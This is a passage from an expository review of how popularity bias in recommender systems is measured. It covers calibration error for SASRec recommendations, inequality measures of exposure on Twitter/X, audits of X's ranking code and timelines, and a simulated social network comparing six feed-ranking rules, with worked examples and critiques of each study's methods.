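Plotting τ̂ against τ gives the calibration curve. A curve above the diagonal means the recommendations are too popular, and a curve below it means they are not popular enough. This user's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it because the list covers too narrow a range of popularity, leaving out both the obscure films and the biggest hits that the user likes.

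The Popularity Calibration Error (PCE) is the average of the squared differences:

PCE = (1 ÷ number of levels) × sum over levels of (τ − τ̂)²

For this user it is 0.24/5 = 0.048. Popularity lift would be 0, because the items in the history and the list both average 210 ratings. The log popularity difference would be 0.80, which suggests that the recommendations are more than twice as popular as the history. So only one of the two older measures would indicate that something is wrong, and neither identifies the problem.

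PCE squares the errors, so it does not show their direction. Schirmer and colleagues accept this because squaring keeps opposite errors from canceling out when they average over users. They use the curve to find the direction.

Their measures have a weakness that the table of requirements does not show. They use only the order of items by popularity, so a gap in popularity between two films counts only if a film in the user's history falls inside it. For a user whose films all have fewer than 600 ratings, a list of films with 600 ratings each and a list of films with 30,000 each get the same curve and the same PCE.

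Short lists also produce some error by chance. Ten items drawn at random from a user's own long history would have an average PCE of about 0.02, and 100 items about 0.002. This is one reason to score long lists. Schirmer and colleagues scored the top 100, although hardly anyone looks at that many recommendations.

### Recommendations less popular than the history

The researchers applied the measures to SASRec, a neural network that reads a user's choices in order and predicts the next one. Many platforms use this kind of model. They trained SASRec on four datasets: Foursquare check-ins in Tokyo, two sets of MovieLens ratings, and beer reviews from RateBeer.

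| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per user | Interactions per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare Tokyo | 2,293 | 15,177 | 216 | 33 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,416 | 166 | 292 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 18,345 | 144 | 1,089 |
| RateBeer | 12,221 | 53,674 | 215 | 49 |

On Foursquare, the popularity of the recommendations matched users' histories well on average. On the other three datasets, the recommendations were mostly less popular than users' past choices. The shift was small, with about 45 per cent of an average user's history less popular than the middle item on the list, compared with 50 per cent for a perfect match. It was largest in the middle and upper part of the lists. The least popular recommendations were, if anything, slightly too popular, so the lists also covered too narrow a range of popularity, like the one in the invented example.

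Schirmer and colleagues then tried several remedies that change the trained model's output without retraining it. Inverse Popularity Ranking lowers each item's score according to its popularity, and PopSteer switches off the parts of the network that respond to popularity. Both are designed to recommend less popular items to every user. Both increased the mismatch in popularity between users' recommendations and their histories, and somewhat lowered accuracy.

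Another remedy, Personalized Popularity, raises the scores of items the user has already chosen. It reduced the mismatch between the recommendations and each user's taste for popular items. On Foursquare, it did so without the steady loss of accuracy seen elsewhere, because people go back to the same places. On films, its strongest setting recommended items that were too popular for users' tastes.

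The researchers' own method, SPREE, adjusts each user's recommendations separately. They fed the model 5,000 artificial users who chose only very popular items and 5,000 who chose only very obscure ones, and took the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two groups as a "popularity direction". A second, simpler model uses the first model's internal numbers for a real user to estimate whether the recommended list is too popular or too obscure for that user's taste. SPREE then shifts those numbers along the popularity direction, moving them further when the estimated mismatch is larger.

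To test whether the individual adjustment mattered, they also shifted everyone's recommendations by the same amount towards less popular items. They compared the strongest settings that lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, by no more than 10 per cent. The last column shows the change in typical popularity, converted from their logarithmic popularity scores.

| Dataset | PCE, original model | PCE, SPREE | PCE, same shift for everyone | Popularity after the same shift |
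|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.509 | −64% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.434 | −37% |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.378 | −10% |

SPREE reduced the mismatch on all three, and on RateBeer from 0.321 to 0.293, while the overall popularity of the recommendations stayed almost the same. It made some users' lists more popular and others' less popular. The uniform shift more than doubled the mismatch on Foursquare and MovieLens 1M. On MovieLens 20M, the recommendations were already less popular than users' histories, yet a small further push toward less popular items reduced the mismatch slightly more than SPREE did. The researchers do not explain this exception.

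These PCE values are useful for comparing methods on one dataset, but their size is hard to interpret. With either set of levels that Schirmer and colleagues describe (0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 or 0.1), the printed formula cannot give more than about 0.37, even if every recommendation is more popular than everything in the user's history, yet several of the scores are higher. The researchers may have summed the squared differences instead of averaging them, which would not change the order of the methods.

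### Does bias always favour popular items?

Many remedies assume that a recommender's lists are too popular and only lower their popularity. That assumption was wrong for SASRec on three of these datasets, judged against users' own histories. A platform that applied such a remedy without first checking whether its lists were too popular for its users could make recommendations worse for most of them and still report a better ARP.

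The result does not overturn the earlier findings that niche users get lists much more popular than their tastes. Daniil and colleagues found that recommendations on MovieLens 1M were much more popular than the items in users' histories, but they used different algorithms (BPR and NeuMF) and short lists. The first ten places can be full of hits while the next 90 include much less popular items, because the number of hits is limited. The curves are also averages over all users, so lists that are too obscure for mainstream users can hide lists that are too popular for niche users. Schirmer and colleagues did not publish separate curves for the two groups. Repeating the test on the top ten, with users divided by taste, would show how much of the disagreement comes from list length.

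### What a history leaves out

Lift, the log popularity difference, UPD and PCE all treat a user's past choices as a record of their taste. Schirmer and colleagues say that the true preference is unknown and that the history is an estimate of it. This estimate can be biased in the same direction as the recommender. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) notes that popularity affects which items people come across, and so which items enter their history. It treats this influence as part of the user's actual experience and tries to remove only the additional influence of popularity that the user's history does not support.

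That is a reasonable choice for a system with no other data, but it means a platform can influence the standard by which it is judged. For example, a person might pick hits half the time if all films were equally visible. If a service shows this person mostly hits for a year, hits may come to make up 70 per cent of the history. A list with 70 per cent hits would then look perfectly matched, and a list with 50 per cent would look too obscure, although it is closer to what the person would have chosen.

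The error can also go the other way. If the system leaves out films the user has seen, good recommendations for someone who has seen most of the famous films must be less popular than that person's history. This could explain some of the shortfall on MovieLens, and none of the four measures would distinguish it from a shortfall caused by misjudging the user's taste.

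## Posts and their authors on Twitter

Most of the measures so far use past interactions to decide what is popular, and a film or song can collect these for years. A post on a social network starts with none and has only hours to reach readers. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recorded the timelines of 463 volunteers and found that three quarters of the posts shown were less than 12 hours old. A cutoff based on past interactions would put nearly every new post in the long tail.

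Researchers usually compare authors instead of posts. They add up the exposure of everything an author posted over some period and use the author's follower count as the measure of popularity. Followers have asked to see an author's posts, so an author with a million followers would reach more readers than one with a hundred even if the platform showed the newest posts first. Studies of Twitter (renamed X in 2023) differ mainly in how they account for this advantage.

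### Impressions as income

Twitter's staff could see how often the platform displayed each post. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2021) counted an impression when at least half of a post was visible for at least half a second. They also counted profile clicks, likes, retweets (sharing a post with one's own followers), replies and quote tweets (sharing a post with a comment added).

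The data cover more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021 and had at least one follower. They include authors whose posts got no response, with a count of zero, but only if Twitter selected at least one of their posts for somebody's timeline. Leaving out authors whose posts Twitter never selected makes exposure look more equal than it was, just as omitting items that nobody saw lowers a Gini index.

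The researchers treated impressions like income and borrowed seven measures of inequality from economics, including the Gini index. The table shows their values for ten invented authors who received 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 20 and 30 impressions, 100 in all.

| Measure | What it computes | Ten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Inequality across all pairs of authors | 0.51 |
| Atkinson index | Inequality with adjustable weight on the authors at the bottom | 0.23 |
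| Percentile ratio (80/20) | Impressions of the author at the 80th percentile ÷ impressions of the author at the 20th | 20/1 = 20 |
| Share ratio (80/20) | Total for the top 20% of authors ÷ total for the bottom 20% | 50/2 = 25 |
| Share of the top X% | Percentage of all impressions that go to the top X%, here the top 10% | 30% |
| Percentage of equal share | Percentage of authors, counted from the bottom, who together have half of the impressions | 80% |
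| Equivalent to the top X% | Percentage of authors, counted from the bottom, who together have as much as the top X%, here the top 10% | 70% |

The Atkinson index has a setting, ε, for how much inequality at the bottom should matter:

Atkinson index = 1 − [average of V^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε)) ÷ average of V

V is the number of impressions each author received. The table uses ε = 0.5, as Lazovich and colleagues did. When ε is 1, the geometric mean replaces the term in square brackets and its outer power, and the index for the ten authors rises to 0.44. A single author with no impressions then makes the geometric mean zero and raises the index to its maximum of 1, however equally impressions are distributed among the other authors. An ε of 1 or more would therefore have been useless for Twitter, where many authors had no impressions.

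Zeros can also make the two ratios impossible to calculate. If the two lowest authors in the example had no impressions, both calculations would divide by zero. On Twitter, the 80/20 ratios could be calculated only for impressions, because at least a fifth of authors had no likes, retweets or other responses.

### How unequal exposure was in August 2021

The Gini index of inequality was above 0.95 for impressions, likes, retweets and the other three responses, and the top 1 per cent of authors received more than 70 per cent of each. Lazovich (2022) reports, in a summary with the same title, that the top 1 per cent received almost 80 per cent of impressions and almost 90 per cent of quote tweets. With an 80 per cent share, the average author in the top 1 per cent would have nearly 400 times as many impressions as the average author outside it.

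The measures ranked the types of response by concentration in mostly the same order. Profile clicks were the least concentrated, and retweets and quote tweets were the most concentrated. The concentration of retweets and quote tweets matters for later exposure because each one can show the post to new readers.

These figures do not show how much of the inequality came from Twitter's ranking. An author who posted once in August counts the same as one who posted hundreds of times, and follower counts were very unequal to begin with, so a chronological timeline would also have produced a high Gini index. Twitter could have measured how high, because it kept nearly two million users on a timeline without recommendations. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, an earlier study by Huszár and colleagues used this control group to measure the reach of political posts. Lazovich and colleagues did not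 use it, and compared different kinds of recommendation to look for the source of the inequality.

### Posts from accounts the reader does not follow

Twitter's timeline mixed posts from accounts the reader followed (in-network) with posts from other accounts (out-of-network). An out-of-network post might appear because someone the reader followed had liked it, or because the system had inferred shared interests from who follows whom. Twitter logged the source of each impression, so Lazovich and colleagues could calculate inequality separately for each source.

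Impressions of in-network posts were the least unequally distributed among authors. Lazovich reports that the top 1 per cent of authors received about 77 per cent of in-network impressions but close to 99 per cent of impressions from some kinds of out-of-network suggestion. Authors who benefited from the more concentrated sources also had more followers.

Lazovich and colleagues propose the shape of the network as the explanation. A new follower adds one possible reader for in-network posts, so in-network impressions should grow roughly in proportion to followers. Out-of-network suggestions can also reach that follower's own followers, so each new follower adds many more paths to readers.

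The researchers then grouped authors by follower count. Average impressions rose with followers at a similar rate for in-network posts and for the miscellaneous out-of-network suggestions. But among authors with few followers, out-of-network impressions were distributed much more unequally than in-network ones. A small author might be lucky and reach many strangers, while most others with the same number of followers reached hardly any. This difference in inequality nearly disappeared among authors with the most followers.

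Part of that gap may arise because authors got fewer impressions from out-of-network suggestions. If a system gave out one impression for every ten authors by lottery, at least nine in ten authors would get none, so the Gini index would be at least 0.9 even though everyone had the same chance. However, the top 1 per cent of authors would get only about 15 per cent of the impressions. The smaller number of impressions alone is therefore unlikely to explain a share close to 99 per cent.

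### Which measure the researchers recommend

Lazovich and colleagues rated the seven measures on eight criteria. These are five of them:

| Measure | Same meaning for any number of authors | Adjustable | Easy to explain | Stable | Shows differences clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top X% | Yes | Yes | High | High | High |
| Gini index | Yes | No | Low | High | Medium |
| Atkinson index | Yes | Yes | Low | High | Medium |
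| Percentile and share ratios | Yes | Yes | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Equivalent to the top X% | No | Yes | Medium | High | Low |
| Percentage of equal share | No | No | High | High | Low |

They prefer the share of the top X per cent because anyone can understand that the top 1 per cent of authors get 80 per cent of the impressions, whereas a Gini index of 0.95 means little to most product teams. In their ratings, its only weakness is that the share for all authors cannot be calculated from the shares within subgroups, such as countries.

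They say the Gini index has this property and that the overall index is the average of the subgroup indices, weighted by size. This is not true in general. If everyone in one group has 1 impression and everyone in an equally large group has 9, both groups have a Gini index of 0, but the combined index is 0.4.

The top 1 per cent's share of impressions is a good summary of dominance but a poor measure of how the least popular authors fare. If a platform took every impression from the bottom half of authors and gave them to authors just below the top 1 per cent, the share would not change, but the Gini index would rise. To cover the long tail, the top share needs to be reported with another measure, such as the Gini index or the percentage of authors who got no impressions.

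Lazovich and colleagues also warn that none of these measures can replace comparisons between demographic groups.

### Exposure per follower and per post

Several of the same researchers allowed for audience size and activity directly in another study at Twitter. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) divided each author's impressions by followers and posts:

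Normalised impressions = unique impressions ÷ [(1 + posts) × (1 + followers)]

Several displays to the same reader count once, and adding 1 to the post and follower counts prevents division by zero. An author with 99 followers and 9 posts who gets 500 impressions scores 500/(10 × 100) = 0.5. An author with 9,999 followers, 9 posts and 20,000 impressions scores only 0.2, despite having 40 times as many impressions.

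Belli and colleagues called users "amplified" if they scored above the median user in the United States. Twitter did not record race, so the researchers compared the share of amplified users in each county with the racial makeup of its population, using posts from nine days in September 2021. When they gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users, a county whose White share of the population was 10 percentage points higher had a share of amplified users about 1.5 points lower. They describe the link with the Black share of the population as not significant, but their estimate is small and positive, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The Black share explains less than 1 per cent of the variation between counties. These county-level comparisons do not show how individual Black or White authors fared.

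The formula assumes that impressions should grow in proportion to both followers and posts. An author who posts 50 times a day is unlikely to get 50 times the attention of one who posts once, so very active authors will tend to look disadvantaged. Old accounts may also have many followers who no longer use the platform.

### Comparing posts shown with posts published

Bouchaud and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded the posts on their screens. They then collected what the accounts these volunteers followed had published, whether or not Twitter had shown it to them. This method required neither Twitter's logs nor an assumption about followers. The main analysis covers March and early April 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the company.

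The accounts that a volunteer followed differed greatly in how much they published, with an average Gini index of 0.72. Among the posts from those accounts that Twitter showed, the index was 0.83. The most active 10 per cent of accounts wrote more than half of all the posts, and the 10 per cent shown most often wrote more than 70 per cent of the posts shown. The 0.72 is a baseline for the 0.83, because it describes what the volunteers would have seen if Twitter had shown them everything. The figure of 0.95 for the whole platform has no such baseline.

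Some of the increase in the Gini index from 0.72 to 0.83 could happen without any favouritism. Suppose four accounts publish 6, 2, 1 and 1 posts, which gives an index of 0.40. A reader who sees half of the ten posts might get 3, 1, 1 and 0 of them, which is as close to proportional as whole posts allow, and the index rises to 0.45. Any selection tends to drop some accounts that post rarely. Comparing Twitter's selection with the same number of posts drawn at random would show how much of the increase comes from Twitter's choices.

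To see which accounts gained, the researchers calculated amplification for a group of accounts:

Amplification = [(group's posts shown ÷ group's posts published) ÷ (all posts shown ÷ all posts published) − 1] × 100%

If Twitter shows 100 of 1,000 published posts, including 10 of the 50 by small accounts, the rates are 10 and 20 per cent and small accounts have an amplification of +100 per cent. These are some of the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

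| Accounts followed | Amplification | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 576 followers | +97.5% | 35 to 183 |
| More than 110,000 followers | −9.8% | −17 to −3 |
| Fewer than 1.4 posts a week | +162.4% | 46 to 319 |
| More than 10 posts a day | −21.8% | −25 to −18 |

Twitter made exposure more unequal and also favoured small and quiet accounts. Both can be true because the Gini index, which measures inequality, does not depend on which accounts get the most exposure. A likely reason is that Twitter favoured particular accounts for each reader. Posts from accounts in a volunteer's own close-knit community appeared at twice the expected rate, although these were only 4.1 per cent of the accounts that volunteers followed.

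Posts that never got a like were 88 per cent less visible than their share of published posts would suggest. The researchers counted likes weeks later, and a post that hardly anyone sees has little chance of getting one, so this does not prove that Twitter showed these posts less because they lacked likes. The feedback loop described in the first section happens here within a day.

The method works only for accounts that the reader follows, because for other accounts there is no natural list of what Twitter could have shown instead. About 37 per cent of the posts on the volunteers' timelines came from these other accounts. For 85.5 per cent of volunteers, these accounts tended to have fewer followers than the ones the volunteers had chosen to follow. This result and the 2021 finding that out-of-network suggestions favoured authors with many followers could both be true, because people mostly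 follow well-known accounts, and an author can have fewer followers than those accounts but still far more than the average Twitter user. The platform had also changed in the meantime.

The volunteers were not typical users. They had heard about the study through the press or advertisements and used Twitter on a computer. Too few leaned far right for the researchers to analyse that group. The results are evidence about these volunteers' timelines in 2023, and the wide intervals for small accounts leave the size of the effect uncertain.

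### Audits during the 2024 US election

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) studied posts from accounts that a reader does not follow. They created 120 X accounts and collected 9.79 million posts from the recommended "For You" timeline between 2 October and 19 November 2024. A quarter of the accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, a quarter right-leaning ones, a quarter a balanced mixture, and the rest nobody. The accounts did not like or share anything.

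The researchers assumed that the first 20 per cent of posts in a timeline get 70 per cent of the attention, so they gave more weight to posts near the top. They then used the Gini index to measure how unequally each account's timeline spread this weighted exposure over the authors in it. The index averaged more than 0.45, and was highest for the right-leaning accounts and lowest for those that followed nobody.

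Ye and colleagues conclude that X favours a few very popular accounts, but the Gini index doesn't measure how many followers the favoured authors have. Its value here is also hard to compare with others because it leaves out every author who never appeared, and because the weighting itself adds inequality. In a single timeline of 500 posts by 500 different authors, the weights alone would give an index of about 0.67. Pooling many timelines evens this out for authors who appear often, but not for those who appear once. The differences in the index between the four groups are more informative than the values themselves.

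Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) measured follower counts in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 X accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose what each account liked and whom it followed, based on an invented person's age, background and politics. Each account split its time between the "For You" timeline and the "Following" timeline, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

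In the "Following" timeline, 64.5 per cent of posts came from authors with more followers than the median in the sample. In "For You" the share was about 67 per cent, a relative increase of 3.4 per cent, with an interval from 6.1 per cent lower to 16.7 per cent higher. On average, the audit found no clear bias towards authors with many followers, but the results differed by political leaning. The share in "For You" was 38.4 per cent higher than in "Following" for right-leaning accounts and 11.0 per cent lower for left-leaning accounts.

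The cause of the difference is unclear. The two groups followed different authors, so they may have started with different shares of popular authors. X also influenced the chronological baseline, because the accounts had chosen whom to follow from its suggestions. All the accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently.

Other work suggests that popularity alone doesn't describe which accounts gained exposure after Musk bought Twitter. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) compared chronological and algorithmic feeds from between the purchase and Twitter's renaming as X. Businesses, government officials and others whom Twitter had verified under its old rules got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified accounts or those that paid for verification. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure, probably because they posted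 more agitating content and got attention from Musk, whose account was the most central in the network.

### Does overall inequality reflect gaps between groups?

Platforms often do not know their users' race or gender, so a measure that doesn't need this data would be convenient. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Gini index and the top 1 per cent's share could replace comparisons between groups.

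The Gini index of likes and the gap between group averages can change independently. Suppose three people in one group have 10, 20 and 30 likes and three people in another have 40, 50 and 50. The Gini index is 0.25, and the group averages are 20 and 46.7. If the person with 10 likes and one with 50 swap groups, the index stays at 0.25 but both groups now average 33.3. If likes instead move only between members of the same group, the index can fall while the gap stays the same.

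Ghosh and colleagues studied 174,600 American authors whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. These authors wrote 269 million posts in 2021. For each day of that year, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the inequality of likes and retweets across all authors and the differences between the averages of groups defined by gender, race, age or political affiliation. They had no data on impressions.

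On days when overall inequality was higher, the average gap between groups also tended to be larger. The rank correlation reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for pairs such as race and gender. It was weaker for the ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups, and not significant for political affiliation alone.

Viral posts could produce much of this pattern. A post with a million likes raises both the top 1 per cent's share that day and the average of whichever group its author belongs to. The researchers measured the average gap in likes and retweets as a count, not relative to the day's total, so it grows on any day with unusually high engagement. The correlations show that the two kinds of inequality rise and fall together from day to day, but not that changing the algorithm to lower the Gini index would narrow the gap between groups, although the paper's title suggests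 it can. Ghosh and colleagues say that showing this would take a controlled experiment.

### How X's ranking has changed

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the code that X published in September 2025 to trace how a post reaches a timeline. The system collects about 1,700 candidate posts, discards any more than 48 hours old, and predicts how likely the reader is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each remaining post. Each post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions.

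The system then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the author and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from a stranger keeps 56 per cent of its score. X can override these default values. The penalty for strangers' posts should favour authors who already have followers, though its effect depends on how many strangers' posts X collects before scoring.

In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for readers who followed the author and by 2 for other readers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applied these boosts, but the prediction model still took as input whether an author had paid. X did not publish the model, so the effect of this input cannot be determined. The researchers list 13 unpublished parts, including the real values of the 30 weights, which are all set to zero in the published code.

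X replaced this system's code with a new release on 20 January 2026. PPC Land reports that the new ranking model uses the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, one component collects posts from followed accounts, and the model predicts each reader's reactions from their past likes, replies, reading time, blocks and other behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version, and the audits of 2021 to 2024 all describe earlier ones.

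Language models can favour popular authors even when the authors are not named. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to choose 10 posts from sets of 100 written by survey participants on Twitter. Given only the text, the models chose posts whose authors averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over. When the models were also given likes and retweets, the average for the chosen posts rose to about 116,000. A few very large accounts can dominate such averages. X's new model learns from readers' behaviour, whereas these models followed written instructions, so the experiment does not predict what X's timeline will show.

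### What outsiders can still measure

Researchers without X's cooperation can record the timelines of volunteers or test accounts and check whether posts in "For You" come from larger accounts than posts in the chronological "Following" feed, and for which readers. Calculating the share of all authors who got no impressions, or the share of impressions that went to the top 1 per cent, requires impression counts for every author on the platform, which these recordings don't provide.

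Researchers cannot get that count from the published code either, but they can use the code to decide what data to request. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the real weights and for the scores of otherwise identical posts with and without paid verification. The data may be hard to get. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to meet its obligations to give researchers access to data.

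## Posts in a simulated social feed, 2026

A simulator stores every post and every feed, so researchers can measure what share of posts reached nobody, which they cannot do with recordings of real timelines. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small social network and changes only the rule that ranks the posts. Ranking by popularity left 98 per cent of posts unseen when the rule drew on the whole network, and 26 per cent when most of each feed came from accounts the reader followed. However, the rule based on followed accounts steadily favoured creators with many followers, while the network-wide rule did not.

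### The network and the six rules

The simulator, YSocial, imitates a platform such as X or Bluesky. In the main experiment, 1,000 agents (simple programs that stand in for users) interact for 30 simulated days in hourly rounds. Daily activity patterns follow Bluesky data. An active agent publishes a post 30 per cent of the time, comments on one 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise reacts to one or shares it. To comment or react, the agent requests a feed of 12 posts and picks one at random. Posts can appear in feeds for 36 hours.

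These settings come from the November 2026 version of the study. The July version used 60 days, feeds of ten posts and a 72-hour lifetime, and the change in settings altered one of the study's main conclusions.

The researchers built the network by adding agents one at a time and connecting each to ten existing agents, favouring those with many connections. The average agent has about 20 connections and the best-connected has 182. Connections are mutual, so an agent's connections are also its followers, and they don't change during a run.

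| Rule | Where the posts come from | What puts a post first |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first (baseline) | All eligible posts | Time of publication |
| Popularity | All eligible posts | Number of reactions, including dislikes |
| Similar users | Posts liked by agents with overlapping likes | Number of similar agents who liked it |
| Followed, newest first (baseline) | 60% from followed accounts, 40% from all posts | Time of publication |
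| Followed, popularity | The same 60/40 split | Number of reactions |
| Weighted mix | Followed accounts, popular posts and posts liked by similar agents | Weighted sum of recency, following, past likes, topic and similar agents' follows |

The researchers compared the two rules that ignore the follower network with the first baseline, and the two that use it with the second. They ran each rule ten times.

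### Counting posts that nobody saw

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, captured the top 100 posts of Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months, but had no data on posts outside the top 100. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, partly solved this problem on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking rule. They looked for sets of posts with identical text by different authors, published within two hours of each other. In 33 per cent of 64,853 such sets, a feed's top 50 included one copy but not another. This identifies some posts that a feed could have shown but didn't, though only for texts that several people post, mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings. The method also misses posts that never reached any feed's list, because the researchers drew the copies from those lists.

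Bouchaud and colleagues could list unshown Twitter posts only for accounts that their volunteers followed. YSocial's database contains the full list for every agent, so the researchers can record zero recommendations for a post that doesn't appear in any feed during its 36 hours.

### What the researchers measured

**Recommendation volume** is the number of times a post appears in agents' feeds, including repeat appearances in the same feed. A creator's volume is the total for all of that creator's posts.

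**Concentration** is the Gini index of these volumes, calculated once for posts and once for creators. It includes those with a volume of zero.

**Coverage** is the percentage of eligible posts that appear in at least one feed, or the percentage of creators with at least one such post.

**Visibility by followers** compares 20 groups of creators sorted by number of connections. For each group, the researchers calculated the average creator's share of all recommendations and the number of different agents reached.

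**Popularity reinforcement** shows whether early engagement goes with later exposure. For each age t, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation across posts:

Reinforcement at age t = correlation between [reactions in the first t hours] and [appearances in feeds after that]

If three posts have 4, 1 and 0 reactions after six hours and then appear in 90, 30 and 10 feeds, the correlation between reactions and feed appearances is 1. The results below are averages of this correlation over a post's lifetime.

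### Results for each rule

| Rule | Gini, posts | Gini, creators | Posts shown | Creators shown | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 0.32 | 38.5% | 99.6% | Not reported |
| Popularity | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.8% | 29.2% | 1.00 |
| Similar users | 0.20 | 0.26 | 99.4% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Followed, newest first | 0.57 | 0.37 | 93.1% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Followed, popularity | 0.84 | 0.73 | 74.3% | 99.98% | 0.62 |
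| Weighted mix | 0.46 | 0.43 | 97.6% | 100% | 0.20 |

Newest-first ranking, a common neutral baseline, left more than 60 per cent of posts unseen. Everyone gets the same 12 newest posts, so at busy hours new posts push older ones out before anyone requests a feed. Reinforcement has no meaningful value here because posts leave the feed before they can collect reactions.

The part of the Gini index that comes from unseen posts differs between rules. Newest first left 61.5 per cent of posts unseen, which would give an index of 0.615 if the other posts shared the slots equally. Its actual index was 0.68, so the slots were spread almost equally among the posts it showed. The popularity rule for followed accounts left only about a quarter of posts unseen, which alone would give an index of 0.26. Most of its 0.84 therefore comes from large differences among the posts that did appear.

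The popularity rule also shows every agent the same 12 posts. Agents can react only to posts in their feeds, so these posts gain reactions while the rest stay at zero. A leading post can keep its place until it expires. The newest post then replaces it, because the rule breaks ties by publication time. Since the agents react at random, timing and luck determine which posts lead. In the July version, the correlation reached 0.98 by the time posts were ten hours old.

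The average correlation of 1.00 mostly shows that the few posts with early reactions stay in feeds. More than 98 per cent of posts had no exposure, so they tie at the bottom for both reactions and later appearances. The correlation is weak evidence of whether a post with 30 reactions later appears more often than one with 20.

### Ranking all posts or only followed accounts

When the popularity rule draws mostly on followed accounts, about seven of the 12 slots go to those accounts' most popular posts. Agents follow different accounts, so a post can get a slot in one feed without being popular across the whole network. This is why 74 per cent of posts appeared in at least one feed, compared with 1.8 per cent when all posts were ranked together.

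The same change gives creators with many followers a lasting advantage. A post by the best-connected agent competes for those seven slots in 182 feeds, compared with ten feeds for a post by an agent with ten followers. The best-connected agent's post can therefore collect far more reactions, which raise its rank in all 182 feeds. Under the popularity rule for all posts, followers give no such advantage because every agent can see every post, and the researchers found no link between an agent's number of followers and visibility.

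To check this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment on a random network with the same average number of connections, but in which no agent had more than 37. The creators' Gini index under the followed-popularity rule fell from 0.73 to 0.51. The best-connected 5 per cent of creators received about five times as large a share of recommendations in the original network as in the random one.

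The length of the simulation changes which popularity rule looks more unequal for creators:

| Measure | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini for creators, popularity over all posts | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Creators shown, popularity over all posts | 29.2% | 50.3% | 66.5% |
| Gini for creators, popularity within followed accounts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With one ranking for all posts, the most visible creators change about every 36 hours, so more creators gain visibility as the simulation continues. With followed accounts, well-connected creators remain the most visible, so the index hardly changes. The July version, which ran for 60 days, found nearly the same index for both rules (0.73 and 0.72) and concluded that they concentrate creators' visibility to a comparable degree. That conclusion holds only for a 60-day run. The figures for Twitter authors in August 2021 have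 the same limitation, because inequality over one month can't show whether the same authors dominate the next.

### Why posts and creators can give opposite results

Suppose three creators publish two posts each, and two rules each hand out 18 recommendations:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator A's posts | 6 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Creator B's posts | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Creator C's posts | 6 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
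| Gini index for posts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gini index for creators | 0 | 0.30 |

Rule 2 is fairer to posts, and every post now appears. But rule 1 gave each creator the same total, while rule 2 gives creator A five times as much as creator C.

Similarly, the weighted mix in the simulation lowered the Gini index for posts from 0.57 to 0.46 and raised it for creators from 0.37 to 0.43, compared with a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts.

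Its formula may explain this. A new post gets 0.28 points for recency, which falls to 0.10 after ten hours. A post also gets 0.08 × log(1 + c) points, where c is the number of similar agents, out of at most 100, who follow its creator. If similar agents follow accounts at the same rate as everyone else, about 18 of the 100 follow the best-connected creator and about one follows a creator with ten followers, so their posts get bonuses of 0.24 and 0.06. The best-connected creator therefore has a 0.18-point advantage on every post, which equals the recency points a post loses in its first ten hours. The signals for past likes and topics vary between agents, which spreads recommendations over more posts.

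The weighted mix does not produce the contrast between posts and creators in every network. On the random network, the creators' index was 0.28 under both rules. In a network of 5,000 agents, it was about 0.42 for the weighted mix and 0.48 for the followed-account baseline, so the mix was more equal for creators as well as posts.

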